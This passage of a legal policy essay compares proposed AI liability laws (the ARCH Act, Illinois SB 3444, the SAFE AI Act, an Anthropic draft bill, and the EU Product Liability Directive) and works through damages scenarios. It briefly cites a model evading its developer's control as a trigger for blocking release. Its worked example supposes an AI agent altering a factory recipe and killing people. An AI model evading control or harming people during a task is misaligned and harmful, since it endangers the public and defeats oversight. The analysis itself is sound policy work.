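| SAFE AI Act | A model's unintended action against a third party | Liability for the unintended action | Frontier developers | House discussion draft, December 2026 |

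The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) combines requirements for compute, capability and harm. It puts the 10^26 compute figure in brackets so that each state can choose its own, and it adds together the deaths caused by all of a developer's models over twelve months. The capability requirement will rarely matter in court, because a model's having caused 100 deaths would show that it was capable of causing them. The bill would hold every frontier developer that contributed to a model liable for the whole loss and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. It does not require developers to carry insurance.

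The ARCH Act has drafting problems that a legislature should fix. The bill sets a precise threshold of 100 deaths, but it requires disruption of critical infrastructure to be "significant" without saying how many hours a power failure must last or how many customers it must affect. It also gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", which is unclear when the harm is 100 deaths spread across many families. A court would probably let each victim or bereaved family sue, but the bill should make that clear.

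A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, does more to make the duty grow with the risk. It sets no minimum amount of harm. To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether the developer's safety protocols were "commensurate with the model's capabilities and foreseeable risks", and whether its testing was rigorous and independent enough for a model of that kind. This turns the idea in SB 53's findings into a rule a court can apply. If the developer could not produce six years of safety records, the court could assume the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. The victim would still have to prove a defect, which is harder than proving the model caused the harm.

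The two model bills also differ in which companies they cover. The ARCH Act covers a company only if it has carried out a training run above the compute threshold *and* has a dangerous model. The companion bill requires only one of these, so it can reach a company whose dangerous model took far less compute.

The AI LEAD Act treats AI systems much like other products. Under the text on congress.wiki, a person claiming defective design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), businesses using AI could be liable for misusing or modifying it, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI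 LEAD Act* says the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. This would help existing victims but could not change how careful developers had been.

Rep. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) would instead make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A rule like this would spare Hugging Face, a third party in the July incident, from having to prove what OpenAI did wrong.

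The SAFE AI Act combines liability with regulation. Its outline, announced in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers. The discussion draft, which followed in early December, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

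### A threshold for blocking a release

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with a similar threshold for a different purpose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

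A court applying the ARCH Act adds up harm that has already happened, but Anthropic's draft would require officials to predict the harm, so they could not avoid the dispute among experts.

The draft also treats size and probability differently from the Hand formula. A model with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage over the next year has an expected harm of $2 billion, but a court might not call a 1% risk "imminent". A near-certain loss of $900 million would fall below the threshold even if it were imminent.

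Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is weaker than Congress's FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. A high bar for blocking a model is defensible, because a mistaken ban can deprive many people of something useful. But a regulator also needs the power to order less burdensome precautions when the risk is lower. The SAFE AI outline comes closer to this because it reserves emergency powers for serious and immediate dangers but imposes other safety requirements even when there is no such danger. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring government approval before the release of any advanced model.

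### Proposals to limit liability

Some bills would protect developers from lawsuits if they met certain conditions, a protection known as a safe harbor. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would offer one to developers that disclosed information such as their training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used the AI would still have to meet their usual standards of care.

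Illinois SB 3444, which is separate from SB 315, would protect developers specifically when the harm is very large. Its definition of critical harm includes the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) requires that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and that it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill.

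Supporters of a safe harbor can argue that it gives developers and their insurers some certainty and rewards companies for publishing information that might otherwise be used against them. But a developer can publish a protocol without taking reasonable care. A careless developer would pay for small accidents and be shielded from liability for large ones, even though larger risks call for more care. A better version would set stricter conditions for more capable models and treat compliance as evidence of care that victims could try to rebut.

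### Ninety-nine deaths and a hundred

The ARCH Act and SB 3444 set almost the same threshold but have opposite effects on either side of it. Suppose an AI agent running a vitamin factory changes a recipe, and people die of overdoses. Damages are $5 million per death, and nobody else is seriously hurt. The developer published the required documents and was not reckless, and the victims have a 40% chance of proving it negligent. The table shows what the developer would pay on average if both bills applied to its model.

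| Rule | 99 deaths | 100 deaths | Effect of the last death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence only | $198 million | $200 million | $2 million more |
| ARCH Act | $198 million | $500 million | $302 million more |
| SB 3444 | $198 million | $0 | $198 million less |

Lawyers would fight hardest over the cause of the hundredth death. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would have $302 million at stake in whether that person died of the vitamins or of an existing illness. Under SB 3444, the developer would benefit if investigators found a hundredth death, and the other 99 families would then lose their claims.

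The step matters less before an accident, when the developer doesn't know whether 30 people might die or 300. Under the ARCH Act, a precaution that makes every accident a little milder will still save the developer money on average. Once an accident has begun, the act also gives the developer a strong reason to warn people quickly and keep the number of deaths below 100. SB 3444 weakens that incentive while a quick warning could still save lives.

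A legislature could make liability rise gradually instead of jumping at 100 deaths. For example, the developer might owe a share of the damages without proof of fault. That share would rise from zero at 50 deaths to the full amount at 150, and negligence law would cover the rest. In the vitamin case, the developer would pay an average of about $343.5 million for 99 deaths and $350 million for 100, so the hundredth death would add about $6.5 million instead of $302 million. This rule is harder to explain to voters, but much less money would depend on one disputed death.

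### Overriding state law

A federal law can preempt, or override, state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks the harm from its preemption would outweigh the good from the rest of the draft.

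Developers reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty, and a model released in California reaches people in every other state. But states can experiment while Congress remains undecided, and the first federal standard may be too weak. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would combine a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws. By early December, Hashim and colleagues had described three major federal bills, none of which would preempt stronger state laws.

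For victims, the wording of a preemption clause can matter more than the rest of a bill, because most American tort law is state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued for negligence after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from adding their own "requirements" for certain approved medical devices also barred his claim. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a musician who had lost an arm after an injection to sue the drug's maker, because the law on drug labels had no such clause and Congress had not meant to replace state lawsuits.

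An AI law that barred states from imposing "requirements" on developers might therefore end the lawsuits the Trump administration says it wants to rely on. Congress can avoid this with a savings clause, a provision that leaves other claims in place. Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills have one, and Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft has a broader one. Her draft aims to create a single national rulebook, but the clause would probably preserve many general state laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*.

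### Product liability in the EU

The EU relies on its AI Act to prevent harm and on product liability to compensate victims. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, doesn't require the harm to be catastrophic. A victim must prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive also removes an option that let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products at €70 million.

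The required level of safety already grows with the danger. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's highest court held that a pacemaker from a batch with a potential defect could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. The court reasoned that people who depend on such a device are entitled to expect a very high level of safety. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI system that controls a ventilator.

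Under the development-risk defense, manufacturers are not liable if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the court held that this state of knowledge includes the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's practice. Its legal adviser suggested that a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal might not be accessible to a European manufacturer. But he thought that one isolated expert's warning, if accessible, could defeat the defense.

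The believed size of the impact matters less to this defense than to negligence, because a manufacturer cannot excuse itself just because most experts were unworried. An English judge took a strict view in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), where patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Although no test at the time could identify the infected bags, the judge rejected the defense because doctors already knew that some bags carried the virus. AI developers are in a similar position if they know that their models sometimes misbehave but cannot tell when.

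The new directive makes the defense harder to use for software that a manufacturer still controls, because knowledge gained after the sale also counts. A developer that offers a model through an interface therefore has to keep up with later research. Countries may also exclude the defense for certain products if that serves the public interest.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, for losses such as death, injury, damage to private property and destroyed personal data, so it would not have helped a company like Hugging Face. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's carelessness had caused its system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw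 the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI must still rely mainly on each country's negligence law.

### Open weights and new competitors

Strict liability could discourage developers from publishing their models' weights, since they earn little from a free model. The ARCH Act would make a developer that published weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. The companion bill would also keep the original developer responsible for changes it should have known its release would make possible.

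The reply is that a developer can't reverse the choice to publish weights, so it should consider the worst foreseeable uses beforehand. The ARCH Act doesn't apply to most open models, because it covers only catastrophic harm and developers above the compute threshold. Its time limit is harder to defend, because published weights work just as well in year six as in year five. A legislature could instead ask whether the model still added to the danger when the harm happened, since by then many other models may have had the same abilities.

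The EU excludes free and open-source software from product liability if its makers supply it outside commercial activity. This protects hobbyists, but a company that builds the software into its own product can still be liable. The exclusion may not protect a large developer that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

The other common objection is that heavy duties entrench the companies that already dominate AI. Audits that cost $5 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million, but 10% of the revenue of one that brings in $50 million. This is a good reason to reduce paperwork for small companies, as SB 53 does, but a weaker reason to excuse them from paying for harm, because liability depends on the damage a company does, not its size. A new company may even have an advantage over an established one if it has too little money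 to pay a judgment against it.

LawAI argues in its commentary on SB 1047 that strict liability would not block worthwhile innovation, because a model that creates more value than harm should still be profitable. This is less likely to hold when the developer is not paid for most of the benefits, as with free models.

Established companies can also entrench themselves by helping to write lenient rules. Developers know a great deal about the technology, so OpenAI's support for SB 3444 and Anthropic's draft don't prove that either proposal is bad. But a legislator should check whether a bill reduces its sponsor's own liability, and whether a competitor with better safety practices would benefit from the bill. Under SB 3444, a developer that spent $200 million on the best available precautions would get the same protection after a catastrophe as one that published the required documents and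 did little else.
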